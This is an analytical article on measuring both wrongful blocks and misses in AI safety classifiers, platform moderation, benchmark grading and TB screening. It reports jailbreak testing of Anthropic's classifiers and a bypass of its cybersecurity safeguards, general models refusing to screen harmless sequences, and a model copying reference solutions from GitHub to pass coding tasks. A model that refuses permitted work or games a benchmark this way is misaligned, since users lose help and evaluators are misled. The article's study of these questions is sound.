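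| Improved method, chemical weapons only | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers | Over 95% of held-out test attacks blocked, against 14% without classifiers |

For the human testing, Anthropic invited 405 people, of whom about 183 took an active part, and offered up to $15,000 for a successful report. The participants failed to break the system, but it refused nearly half of all requests, a rate the researchers acknowledge was impractically high. The version with the 0.38-point increase in refusals faced only automated tests, on 5,681 held-out attempts.

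The researchers chose thresholds for that version that caught the most attacks without exceeding fixed limits on wrongful blocks. The limits included a rise of at most half a percentage point on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and at most five points on OR-Bench. Stating these limits makes the trade-off between wrongful blocks and missed attacks explicit, which few operators do.

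The 0.38-point increase comes from 5,000 random conversations, so it amounts to about 19 extra refusals. Anthropic later described it as an increase in refusals of harmless queries, although the researchers had sampled all traffic, not only traffic confirmed to be harmless. Misuse is so rare that this probably makes little difference. More importantly, Sharma and colleagues found that the increase was more noticeable for chemistry questions, so students and chemists would have been wrongly blocked more often than the average suggests.

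The count of misses has its own measurement error, because it depends on judging whether each answer was harmful. Here a language model made that judgment by comparing each answer with a list of expected details. The researchers found that the highest-scoring reports mostly came from exploiting this grading rather than defeating the classifiers, so some apparent misses gave an attacker little help.

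### The second generation

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that uses less compute and works in two stages. A probe, a very small classifier that reads the main model's internal activity, screens all exchanges and passes about 5.5% of them to a larger classifier. Because the probe does not block exchanges itself, it can raise many false alarms with little effect on users.

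The team ran the system in the background on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 2025, and the system flagged 0.05% of that traffic. They also had testers attack it and three other designs. An attack method counted as a "high-risk" success if it got answers to more than five of the eight target questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Design | Attack attempts | High-risk successes | Successes per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused |
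|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, separate classifiers for requests and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading request and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

This is a much better record than most, since each row has evidence about both errors for the same design. In the side-by-side comparison, the final design refused about a third less than the team's own version of the earlier design (0.05% against 0.073%), and two of the other designs refused less than the final one. The paper instead compares the 0.05% with the 0.38% of a year earlier, which suggests a sevenfold improvement.

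A single success is also thin evidence about misses. At the earlier design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 successes on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The success rate counts only methods that worked on most of the questions, so it isn't a miss rate. It excludes a tester who extracted one harmful answer and then got stuck.

The two-stage design without a probe shows the limits of paid testing most clearly. In the bounty programme, no single method produced answers to all eight questions that were about as detailed as an unguarded model's. But expert testers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks, using automated tools and substantial effort. Whether testers break a system therefore depends on who they are, how much time they have and what their incentives are, as well as on the system.

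Two classifiers with the same average block rate can block harmless requests from biologists at very different rates. When the paper's team set the probe and a conventional classifier to each refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often.

### Claude Fable 5 and its safety margin

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers for cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company set them to block some requests it knew were probably harmless. The company calls this a "safety margin" and made it much larger than for any earlier model. When a classifier flags a request, a less capable model usually answers instead.

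Anthropic said at launch that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That average did not apply to biologists, because the company had intentionally blocked almost all biology queries. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, the model's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56% in independent testing affected by the safeguards, which moved it from second place to 94th.

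Reporting can easily become one-directional even when a company plainly cares about both errors. In two later updates, Anthropic gave a figure only for the error it was trying to reduce. In June, after Amazon researchers reported a way around the cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier and announced that it blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. It acknowledged that harmless coding requests would be flagged more often, but didn't say by how much. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported that a retrained classifier had cut biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85%. It gave no figure for misses, saying only that the classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use content.

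Without a published miss rate for biological weapons, outsiders can't tell how much of the 85% came from a better classifier and how much from a more lenient one, though there may be good security reasons not to publish it. Anthropic says the new classifier is better at subtle distinctions. This is plausible because it revised the rules and the training data, not just the threshold.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the September successor, has more detailed evidence about the cybersecurity classifiers. To check for misses, Anthropic measured the classifiers' recall on a set of harmful examples, which they "fully saturate". A test that a system passes completely can't show whether the next version is better, or how the system handles requests unlike the examples.

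Three outside companies also attacked the safeguards:

| Testers | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Labs | About 74 hours and over 6,500 requests | No working end-to-end exploit from Fable 5.1 alone |
| 10a Labs | Over 6,700 prompts | No output that could be turned into a weapon |
| Gray Swan, chat test | An automated attacker with 100 harmful and 100 dual-use queries | Useful information for two dual-use queries and no harmful ones |

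Trajectory Labs obtained an exploit in four of its sessions, but only with a second model's help. Anthropic says its policy permits what Fable 5.1 contributed, so whether these sessions count as misses depends on what one thinks the policy should permit.

To measure wrongful blocks, Anthropic took cybersecurity-related traffic from two earlier models and had a language model pick out the purely defensive sessions, such as those spent patching a known flaw. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these sessions than Fable 5, but more than Claude Opus 5. This test is more informative than a block rate on all traffic because the sessions are labelled and come from the field where mistakes are concentrated, though it depends on the language model's judgement of what is defensive.

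According to the system card, Fable 5.1 refused 0% of harmless requests on sensitive topics when tested without a system prompt, and 0.34% on Anthropic's own chat service. Readers could easily misread these figures, because they count only refusals by the model itself. Anthropic measured them without the extra classifiers, whose blocks customers can also encounter. The newest version, Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, also has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards.

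Outsiders can test for wrongful blocks by sending harmless questions. seconds0 did this with multiple-choice academic questions in *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, using Claude Opus 4.8 as a control. seconds0 warns that Anthropic can retune the classifier at any time without changing the model, so any measured rate applies only to the time of the test. Such a test also works only if blocks are visible. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, criticised an Anthropic plan to interfere silently with some requests about AI development. The company expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. It abandoned the policy after researchers protested. Users who don't know that a safeguard has acted can't complain about it, so the operator loses one of its few sources of information about wrongful blocks.

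### Open guard models, and screeners that refuse to judge

Anyone can download an open classifier, such as Meta's Llama Guard 3, released in 2024, and measure both errors on their own data. On its own English test set, Meta reported a false-positive rate of 4.0%, down from 8.1% for the previous version, and an F1 score of 0.939, up from 0.877. F1 is an average of precision and recall that is pulled towards the lower of the two. Calculating recall from these figures also requires knowing how much of the test set was harmful. If half was, recall was about 92%, and if three items in ten were, it was about 97%. A 4% false-positive rate would mean 40,000 wrongful blocks per million harmless messages, although test sets usually contain harder cases than ordinary traffic.

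Some developers use a general-purpose model as the classifier, but the model may refuse to do the screening. *BioFirewall* (2026), a proposal for screening genetic designs by AI agents, includes a test with 100 stand-ins for toxin sequences and 100 harmless sequences. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to assess 57 of the toxin stand-ins and 37 of the harmless sequences, and Claude Opus 4.8 refused 71 and 18. The published rates exclude these refusals, so they cover only about half of the test.

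The sequences the models refused to assess could matter more than the ones they assessed, but a score that excludes refusals does not show their effect on false positives or recall. If a laboratory treats a refusal as a block, the false-positive rate is at least 37% for Sonnet 5 and 18% for Opus 4.8. If it lets refused sequences through, recall is at most 43% for Sonnet 5 and 29% for Opus 4.8.

### Appeals as a measure of accuracy

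Social media platforms have run classifiers for longer and on a far larger scale. According to the European Commission, EU law has required all of them to report the accuracy of their automated moderation since February 2024. A platform can estimate this accuracy by having reviewers label a sample, as Meta does for precision. It takes less work to look at complaints users have already filed and count how often the platform reversed its decision.

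Maynard analysed the largest platforms' reports for the second half of 2025 and found that the platforms reversed their decisions in 39.1% of the complaints they ruled on. He called this reversal rate the closest thing the law provides to a "self-graded error rate". Some platforms reported no outcomes, including Google Search, which received 17.8 million complaints.

But 39.1% can't be the share of moderation decisions that were wrong. For the same six months, the eight platforms that Trujillo and colleagues examined reported a precision of at least 86% for their automated systems, so no more than 14% of those removals were mistakes by the platforms' own account. The figures can both be true, because people who appeal are not a random sample of people whose posts a platform removed. Here are two made-up platforms:

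| | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
| Posts removed | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Wrongful removals | 100,000 | 50,000 |
| Share of wrongful removals appealed | 5% | 10% |
| Successful appeals | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Failed appeals, from 1% of correct removals | 9,000 | 9,500 |
| Share of appeals that succeed | 36% | 34% |
| Share of removals reversed on appeal | 0.5% | 0.5% |

Platform A makes twice as many mistakes as Platform B, yet their appeals figures are almost the same. In this example, dividing successful appeals by all appeals greatly overstates the error rate, and dividing them by all removals greatly understates it. Platform A could also halve its successful appeals per removal without making fewer mistakes, if it made the appeal form so hard to find that half as many people used it.

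The example assumes that reviewers decide every appeal correctly. In practice, the platform checks its own work, and a platform that rejected every appeal would report no errors. Zornetta (2026), a legal scholar, argues that transparency is meaningful only if others can verify the figures, and therefore counts the independent audits that the Digital Services Act requires among the law's main innovations.

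Appeals can be more useful for spotting changes. DSA Observatory's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* uses them to examine whether a sudden rise in Meta's enforcement actions meant the company had begun removing more material that broke no rules. If it had, users should have appealed more often, so the article checks the number of appeals and then how many succeeded. This works as long as users' readiness to appeal and reviewers' strictness stay about the same.

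When an outside body reviews platforms' decisions, the platforms are no longer grading themselves, but the cases reviewed are still a selected sample. Appeals Centre Europe, which settles disputes between users and platforms, had ruled on 1,500 cases when Jahangir reported that it had overturned over three quarters of the platforms' decisions. That figure combines decisions that were wrong with cases where the platform hadn't supplied the content for review. Where Appeals Centre Europe could review the content, it overturned about two thirds of decisions on restricted goods and more than half of those on adult nudity, according to its *Transparency Report* (2025).

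The Centre also hears from people who think a platform wrongly left up content such as hate speech, so its cases can reveal misses. But nobody will complain about an illegal sale that suits both buyer and seller, or about a violating post in a private group whose members all like it.

### What prevalence adds

Meta estimates prevalence from a random sample of views, so a violating post can enter the sample whether or not a user reported it or a classifier scored it. Each post counts in proportion to its views, which makes sense if the aim is to measure exposure.

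Prevalence still doesn't measure recall, because it also depends on how much violating content people would see without moderation. If such content would make up a share b of all views, and moderation prevents a share r of those views, prevalence is roughly b(1 − r). Meta's figure of up to 0.08% for nudity on Facebook would fit a site where b is 0.8% and moderation prevents 90% of those views, but also one where b is 0.16% and moderation prevents half. If people begin posting twice as much nudity and the filters work as well as before, prevalence doubles.

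Prevalence also leaves out wrongful removals, so a platform needs to report precision as well. Together the two figures cover both kinds of error, though they can't be combined to calculate recall.

AI companies could take a similar sample of the exchanges that their classifiers passed to estimate how many gave harmful help. Cunningham and colleagues compare their four designs on computation used, traffic refused and successful attacks per thousand attempts, but none of these measures how many of the passed exchanges gave harmful help. Such exchanges may be so rare that a random sample would need to be enormous, and reviewers would have to read private conversations or trust a language model to do it.

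### A detector whose maker accepts more misses

Turnitin, a company that checks student work for plagiarism, was unusually open about both kinds of error when it launched a detector of AI-written text in 2023. It said the detector wrongly flagged less than 1% of human-written documents, and that keeping this figure low meant it might miss roughly 15% of AI-written text. A false accusation of cheating can seriously harm a student, so the company chose a threshold that let more AI writing through.

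False flags were easier to measure than misses. Turnitin ran the detector on 800,000 academic papers written before the release of ChatGPT, so nearly every flag had to be a mistake. No comparable archive exists for misses. A company can generate AI text and see how much its detector catches, but students use different models, edit the results and mix them with their own writing. The 15% figure was therefore closer to a catch rate on test attacks than to a rate for real classrooms, and it dates from when models were much weaker.

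A teacher who knows both error rates still can't tell how likely a flagged student is to have cheated, because that also depends on how common AI-written essays are. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of human-written essays and misses 15% of AI-written ones, about 90% of its flags are right when one essay in ten is AI-written, but fewer than half are right when one in 100 is.

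## Grading mistakes that are rechecked in one direction

A benchmark grader also sorts cases, marking each of an AI model's answers right or wrong. It may compare the answer with an answer key, run the model's code through tests, or use another language model as a judge. It can fail a correct answer or pass an incorrect one. Papers on coding benchmarks usually call the second mistake a false positive, but it would be a miss if a mark of "wrong" counted as the flag. "Wrongful failure" and "wrongful pass" are therefore clearer names.

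One error in an answer key can cause a grader to fail a correct answer and pass a wrong one. If the key says 12 and the right answer is 14, the grader fails a model that answers 14 and passes a model that answers 12. A fault in an automatic judge can do more damage, because the same judge reads every answer.

### What one-sided regrading does to a score

Suppose a grader marks 80 of a model's 100 answers correct and 20 incorrect, and makes five mistakes in each group. The model actually got 75 + 5 = 80 answers correct.

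| Answers rechecked | Marked right | Marked wrong | Marks still mistaken | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 20 | 10 | 80 |
| Failures only | 85 | 15 | 5 | 85 |
| Passes only | 75 | 25 | 5 | 75 |
| Both | 80 | 20 | 0 | 80 |

The original score was correct because the two kinds of mistake cancelled out. Rechecking only the failures halves the number of mistaken marks but makes the score five points too high, even though every correction is justified.

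More generally, let T be the number of answers that are really right, a the number of wrongful passes and b the number of wrongful failures. If reviewers correct a share v of the wrongful passes and a share u of the wrongful failures, then

score = T + (1 − v)a − (1 − u)b.

Reviewers who correct every wrongful failure but no wrongful passes will report T + a, the true score plus the wrongful passes. If there are no wrongful passes, that score is correct. How much rechecking only failures inflates the score therefore depends on how easily a wrong answer can pass, which varies greatly between benchmarks.

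One-sided regrading can also distort rankings. If two models both deserve 80 and a developer disputes only its own model's failures, that model could lead 85 to 80.

### Twelve faults in one safety test

People tend to recheck the results that bother them, which in a safety test are the alarming ones. Zhang and colleagues compared refusals of harmful and harmless requests in plain and disguised text, and published a list of twelve faults in their own measurements. Three of the faults concern probes they used to look for signs of harm recognition inside the models.

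| | Fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | At first, no refusal rate for plain text to compare with the rate for disguised text | Models look safer |
| 2 | No harmless requests in standard attack tests | Models look safer |
| 3 | The attack judge counted almost any answer as a successful attack | Models look less safe |
| 4 | The refusal judge counted repeating the disguised text as a refusal | Models look safer |
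| 5 | Harmful prompts were longer, so a probe could tell them apart by length | Probe unreliable |
| 6 | Probes could pass a significance test without detecting any content | Probe unreliable |
| 7 | The software recorded "not measured" as "the model did not understand" | Models look safer |
| 8 | One wrong word could make a correct reading of the disguised text count as a failure | Models look safer |
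| 9 | The team tested a probe on the same items they had fitted it to | Probe looks better |
| 10 | A required check for repeated text never ran on some results | Models look safer |
| 11 | Nobody had measured whether models could read the harmless disguised text | Missing evidence |
| 12 | The software saved individual verdicts for only one of three conditions | Missing evidence |

The third fault was the most obvious. The judge was supposed to decide whether an attack had succeeded, but it reported success for 61% to 70% of responses to plain harmless prompts, where there was no attack. On harmful prompts, its success rate was within one percentage point of the share of requests the model hadn't refused. The judge was counting answers as successes whether or not they were harmful, so the team discarded all the judge's figures.

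The fourth fault came from an instruction the team had added, which told the refusal judge to count a response as a refusal if it merely repeated the request. When they later gave the judge 1,500 disguised texts with no response, it labeled every one a refusal. They now recalculate each harm gap without the repeated text and withhold the result if it changes too much.

Six of the faults made models look safer, and Zhang and colleagues argue that this is no coincidence. A broken safety test usually reports that no attack succeeded, and they point out that such a result "does not prompt anyone to look for the bug". By contrast, people soon notice when a judge finds attacks in harmless conversations.

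The count is weak evidence. Seven of the faults affected how safe the models looked, and if each had been equally likely to err in either direction, there would be about a 6% chance that at least six made the models look safer. The first two faults are also the omissions that the paper was written to criticise. How the faults worked is more persuasive evidence, because several of them turned missing or unusable data into an apparently good result.

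### Why capability audits start with failures

When a strong model takes a capability test, failure is more surprising than success. Checking failures first is also efficient, and becomes more so as models improve. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 tasks, 50 of which mark every correct answer wrong. A model that solves half of the other 950 fails 525 tasks, and about 10% of those failures come from the 50 broken tasks. A model that solves 98% of the other 950 fails only 69 tasks, and the broken tasks account for about 72% of those failures.

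For *TheoPhysEval* (2026), Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues asked experts for 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them when it could search the web. The researchers had first marked several more of its answers wrong, but when they consulted the experts, they found subtle errors in the experts' own solutions. In every such case, Astra's answer was right.

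The paper describes no similar review of the answers that matched the key. After the final runs, the researchers looked for ambiguous questions and found two that didn't fully specify which conventions to use. They accepted the conventions the models had chosen, which can also only raise scores.

Even so, 98% is probably close to the true score. The answers are numbers chosen to be hard to guess, so a wrong answer would usually be marked correct only if the model and the expert had made the same mistake. That could happen if both used the same faulty formula, or if the expert had used an AI tool, as some did. A second expert could check for this by solving some of the problems on which Astra's answer matched the answer key.

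### SWE-bench Verified and its rejected solutions

Wrongful passes are much easier to get in coding benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from open-source Python projects. A model receives the project's code and a description of a problem, and writes a patch, a proposed change to the code. The model passes if its patch passes hidden tests, most of which come from the developers' own fix. Those tests may require details that aren't in the description, or fail to check something important.

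The benchmark's creators were mainly worried about unfair failures. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* explains that tests in the original SWE-bench were often too specific and could reject correct solutions, and that some task descriptions were too vague. Three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks to select the 500 in the benchmark.

Many unfair tests survived. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and OpenAI concluded that 59.4% had serious faults. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required specific implementation details. For instance, one task's tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that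 wasn't in the description.

The audit covered 138 tasks that were difficult for o3 and left out the benchmark's other 362. The 59.4% figure is a share of those 138, so it represents about 82 tasks, or 16% of all 500.

OpenAI examined some suspicious passes. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the description didn't mention, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes. OpenAI took this as evidence that the model had seen material about the fix during training. This helped show whether the model had earned its passes, but OpenAI reported no matching audit of whether passing patches fixed the problem.

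### Wrong patches that pass

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, rechecked passing patches from three coding tools. The benchmark runs only the test files that developers changed in their own fix. When the researchers ran all the projects' test files, 7.8% of the passing patches failed.

They then generated tests to compare the behaviour of each passing patch with that of the developers' fix, and found differences in 29.6% of the patches. A difference is not necessarily a mistake, so they examined 77 of these patches by hand and judged 28.6% of the 77 to be certainly wrong. Combining both checks, they estimated that about 11% of passing patches were incorrect and that the tools' scores were about six points too high.

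Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, went further and used a language model to write stronger tests. The model wrote tests for parts of the code that the original tests had missed, then produced plausible but faulty patches and tests that would catch them. The 30 leading systems had produced 11,041 patches that passed the original tests, and the new tests rejected 2,184 of them, or about 20%. The top system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place.

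This regrading is one-sided in the other direction. A patch that has already passed can only keep its mark or lose it, so the new scores can't be higher than the old ones. The stronger tests can also be unfair. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), a review of such methods, Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks before publishing their main results and found that new tests for 53 of them were tied to details of the developers' fix. They corrected or removed those tests. The review recommends measuring both how many wrong patches a stronger test catches and how many valid ones it accepts.

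OpenAI's audit suggests that scores on SWE-bench Verified were too low, and the other two studies suggest they were too high. Subtracting one figure from the other would not give the net error, because OpenAI counted faulty tasks while the others counted faulty patches from different systems.

### Audits that look for both mistakes

OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which describes that audit, estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken. This time OpenAI also looked for weak tests that let incomplete solutions pass. Engineers chose weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, while a review by AI agents and a researcher put the figure at 4.1%.

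The engineers reviewed only the 286 tasks that an automated filter had flagged, so they could correct the filter's false alarms but could not find any faulty tasks it had missed.

In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 731 tasks and repaired or removed 480. In 403 of those, the main fault was a kind that makes correct solutions fail, such as an unstated requirement or a badly configured test program. In 56, it made the task too easy or let incomplete solutions pass. The other 21 had miscellaneous faults.

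Those totals may not reflect the true balance between the two kinds of fault. One of the team's two main audits examined failed attempts and flagged a task if its tests had rejected a reasonable solution, so it couldn't find weak tests. The other could find both kinds of fault, because it compared the instructions, tests and reference solution without looking at any model's results. More than half of the 403 tasks needed changes only to their grading files.

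Some passes were also undeserved because the model had copied the answer. Dan and colleagues report that one leading model copied reference solutions from GitHub, a site that hosts code, on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those tasks. They also cite a competing repair of the benchmark, in which blocking such leaks turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and 15 of its failures into passes.

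*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Yikai Zhang, Mai Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest comparison of where the two mistakes occur. The team audited SWE-Gym, a collection of coding tasks used to train models by reinforcement learning, where a grading mistake gives the model the wrong reward. To confirm that a test was unfair, they had to produce a reasonable fix that the test rejected. To confirm a wrongful pass, they had to run a program that showed the patch breaking something that had worked before.

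In a sample of the original tasks, 74% of those that a small model never solved had tests that rejected correct fixes, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. The rate of wrongful passes varied much less with how often the model passed a task. On tasks that had survived the audit, 26% of passing patches were wrong, with rates between 19% and 36% from tasks the model usually passed to those it rarely passed. The 26% is probably an underestimate, because the two AI auditors did not agree that the patch was correct in another 37% of cases.

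Starting with tasks that models never solve is a good way to find unfair tests, but it can't find wrongful passes because those tasks have no passes to check. A low or high pass rate is also little help in finding wrongful passes.

Correcting the two mistakes also had different effects on training. Models trained on the audited tasks scored 2.4 and 2.7 points higher on two benchmarks than models trained on the original tasks. Adding tests that caught a quarter of the wrongful passes made no detectable difference. Wrongful passes still matter in a benchmark, because each one adds directly to the score.

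### Measurements near Millikan's value

The best-known story about selective rechecking comes from physics. In 1913 Robert Millikan published a value for the charge of the electron, based on his observations of charged oil drops. It was about 0.6% too low, largely because he used the wrong figure for the viscosity of air. In *Cargo Cult Science*, a speech to graduating students, Feynman (1974) said that each later measurement was a little higher than the last. He said this happened because physicists searched for errors when their result was far above Millikan's, but when it was close "they didn't look so hard".

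The published values don't fit this story well. SciPython's *Measurements of the electron charge over time* (2021) lists those its author could find. In units of 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs, Millikan's value was 1.592 and the modern one is 1.602. Later experiments gave 1.592 in 1928, 1.599 in 1929 and 1.603 in 1931, already slightly above the modern value. Two results published in 1936 were 1.607, which is also too high, and 1.585, which is lower than Millikan's.

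DavePhD, a contributor to Skeptics Stack Exchange, rejects Feynman's account and quotes a 1935 review of the evidence that describes two competing values, Millikan's and a higher one that physicists had derived from X-ray wavelengths. On this account, the accepted value changed because a new method exposed the error in the viscosity figure. We can't tell from the published numbers how hard each physicist looked for mistakes, so Feynman may still have been right about some of them, but the long, steady climb he was explaining did not happen.

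Physicists guard against this risk with blind analysis, in which they settle how they will process their data before they can see the result, so they can't search harder for errors when they dislike it. *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics* gives an early example, Dunnington's measurement of the ratio of the electron's charge to its mass. He left one angle in his apparatus unmeasured until he had finished the rest of the analysis, and he couldn't calculate the answer without it. The evidence that such bias has distorted past results is limited. *Blind analysis in Physics experiments* (Golub, 2023), which is sceptical of the practice, quotes two of its advocates, who call the evidence "at least" circumstantial.

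### Regrading both piles without seeing the marks

For a benchmark, the remedy is to draw random samples from the answers marked right and the answers marked wrong, mix them together, and have someone grade them again without knowing the original marks. If R answers were marked right and W wrong, and the reviewers find that a share p of the sampled passes and a share q of the sampled failures were mistaken, then

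corrected number right = R(1 − p) + Wq.

Suppose the example had 10,000 answers instead of 100, with the same proportions. Reviewers regrade 400 passes and 400 failures and find 25 wrongful passes and 100 wrongful failures. The corrected number of right answers is 8,000 × 0.9375 + 2,000 × 0.25 = 8,000, or 80%, with a margin of error of about two points. Most of that uncertainty comes from the passes, because each sampled pass represents 20 answers, while each sampled failure represents five. The reviewers could reduce it somewhat by regrading more passes and fewer failures.

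Hiding the marks matters because a reviewer who knows that a strong model failed a question may look for a reason to overturn the mark, and one who knows that it passed may skim the answer. Reviewers should also work without the answer key at first, since the key may be wrong. In a repair by Dan and colleagues, a second engineer who had not seen the original task or the reference solution solved the revised task from its instructions alone. The team kept the revision only if that engineer's solution passed the hidden tests. This check guards well against unfair tests, but it can't show whether wrong solutions also pass.

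Yikai Zhang and colleagues checked their audit in both directions. Two of the researchers, who didn't know the audit's verdicts, examined 45 test requirements that it had flagged as possibly unfair and 30 that it had not. Both considered 33 of the 45 unfair, so the audit may have flagged too many. Of the 30 unflagged requirements, one researcher considered three unfair and the other considered one unfair. The team also checked a random sample of 79 tasks that the audit had cleared and found unfair tests in two.

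Zhang and colleagues, who ran the refusal tests, similarly checked their refusal judge for both kinds of error. They sampled 200 responses from both sides of the judge's verdicts and had two language models from other families label them without seeing those verdicts. According to these models, 4% to 5% of the responses that the judge called refusals were really answers, and 4% to 5% of those it called answers were really refusals. The similar error rates are reassuring, but the reviewers were also AI models and could make some of the same mistakes as the judge. One of them declined to label 27 of the 200 responses, more often when the original request was harmful. The researchers reported this imbalance and excluded the 27 responses, so the check is weaker for harmful requests than for harmless ones.

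## Health screening: who follows up the people told they are clear

A health screening programme can't recheck past patients whenever it likes, the way a benchmark team can regrade the answers it has kept. People who test positive go on to a second, more accurate test, which usually reveals a false alarm within days or weeks. Those who test negative are sent home without one, so nobody discovers a wrong result until the person falls ill, and even then a doctor may not connect the illness with the earlier test.

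### AI reading of chest X-rays for tuberculosis

More than 10 million people develop tuberculosis (TB) each year, and more than 3 million of them are never reported to health authorities. To find these people, screening teams take chest X-rays in markets, clinics and neighbourhoods, and AI software scores each image for signs of the disease. If the score passes a threshold, health workers ask for a sputum sample, which a laboratory checks for TB bacteria, usually with a genetic test called Xpert.

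The World Health Organization (WHO) has recommended such software since 2021 as an alternative to human readers for people aged 15 or over. According to a review by Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026), *Beyond overall accuracy*, the recommendation is conditional and based on low-certainty evidence. WHO sets no universal threshold. It advises programmes to choose their own and keep monitoring the results.

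dgdalisay, in *The Unverified Negatives*, an essay on this kind of screening, argues that it checks only the alarms. People with symptoms go on to further tests whatever their score, and people with HIV and close contacts of TB patients also get extra follow-up. But a person with none of these risk factors and a low score goes home untested. dgdalisay calls this result an "unverified negative" and counts 40,486 people without symptoms in a Philippine study whom the software cleared and nobody tested. A missed patient can infect a whole household, and if the software began to miss more people, the programme would have no data to show it. According to dgdalisay, WHO's guidelines and its toolkit for choosing thresholds don't say how to check negative results.

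Following up only people with symptoms would miss many cases of TB. *Computer-aided interpretation of chest radiography reveals the spectrum of tuberculosis* (2021) reports that 78.8% of the 99 people with confirmed TB in a South African survey had no symptoms. *Active case finding to detect symptomatic and subclinical pulmonary tuberculosis disease* reports a share of 51% of 1,144 people in a Vietnamese programme. Neither figure includes people with no symptoms and clear-looking X-rays, because they were not tested.

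dgdalisay goes too far in calling the gap a structural property of the programmes and not a matter of resources. The essay itself reports that Xpert cartridges are scarce and that testing everyone with a negative result would use up the whole supply. Testing a small sample, which is what dgdalisay recommends, would not. Nearly all of the 40,486 people were also probably clear, as the software indicated.

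### What the untested people do to the figures

Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds*, screened 52,835 people in Uganda for TB with qXR, which scores X-rays from 0 to 1. The researchers started at the manufacturer's recommended threshold of 0.5 but soon lowered it to 0.2 and then 0.1, so they tested many people whom an ordinary programme would have sent home. Of the 4,587 people who scored between 0.1 and 0.5 and had a valid sputum result, 55 (1.2%) tested positive.

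Nobody tested the remaining 43,886 people, 83% of the total, who had scores below 0.1. The researchers had to assume what share of them had TB. Their main assumption was 0.1%, which fits data from a Ugandan study that offered everyone the test. Their highest was 0.3%, the estimated rate for the whole country.

| Assumed TB rate among people scoring below 0.1 | Recall at a threshold of 0.26 | Recall at a threshold of 0.65 |
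|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 88.0% | 79.0% |
| 0.1% | 83.5% | 75.0% |
| 0.2% | 75.9% | 68.1% |
| 0.3% | 69.3% | 62.2% |

The assumption changes recall by 17 to 19 points, about twice as much as the choice between these two thresholds does. At the recommended threshold of 0.5, recall is 79.1% under the main assumption and 65.6% under the highest. The false-positive rate is about 5% under both.

Testing a random 5,000 of the low scorers would find about five cases if the true rate were 0.1% and 15 if it were 0.3%, which would usually be enough to tell the two rates apart. It would also be expensive for so few patients, since the whole study obtained 7,219 valid Xpert results and found 382 people with TB. At those rates, the 40,486 untested Filipinos would include roughly 40 to 120 people with TB, and more if some of them had scores between 0.1 and 0.5.

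Leaving out low scorers also inflates the false-positive rate, as in the pooled message reviews. Earlier evaluations of this version of qXR included only people with symptoms or abnormal X-rays, and found false-positive rates of 38% to over 50% at thresholds that caught 90% of cases. Sung and colleagues counted everyone they screened and estimated a rate of about 16% with nearly the same share of cases caught.

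The untested people don't always matter this much. *Simultaneous alleviation of verification and reference standard biases* (Keter, Vanobberghen and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed the South African survey, which had used a low threshold and also invited anyone with symptoms to give sputum. About half of the participants had a test. Four ways of handling the rest gave estimates of between 0.7% and 0.9% for the share of the population with TB. In a survey in Lesotho that Chen and colleagues cite, similar choices moved the estimate from 0.83% to 2.72%.

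### Thresholds set by laboratory capacity

Programmes often choose a threshold by how many tests they can run. In *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding*, Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues (2026) describe a Médecins Sans Frontières project in Tondo, a poor and very crowded district of Manila. The team screened up to 87 people a day and the laboratory could take 30 referrals, so the software could refer at most 35% of those screened. The team began with a threshold of 25 on a scale of 0 to 100, but referrals exceeded that limit, so it raised the threshold to 28 after two weeks and to 32 eight months later.

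| Threshold | People screened | Referred by the software | Positive among those tested | Cases found per 1,000 screened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 7,994 | 32.6% | 15.2% | 49 |
| 32 | 5,658 | 24.7% | 17.4% | 42 |

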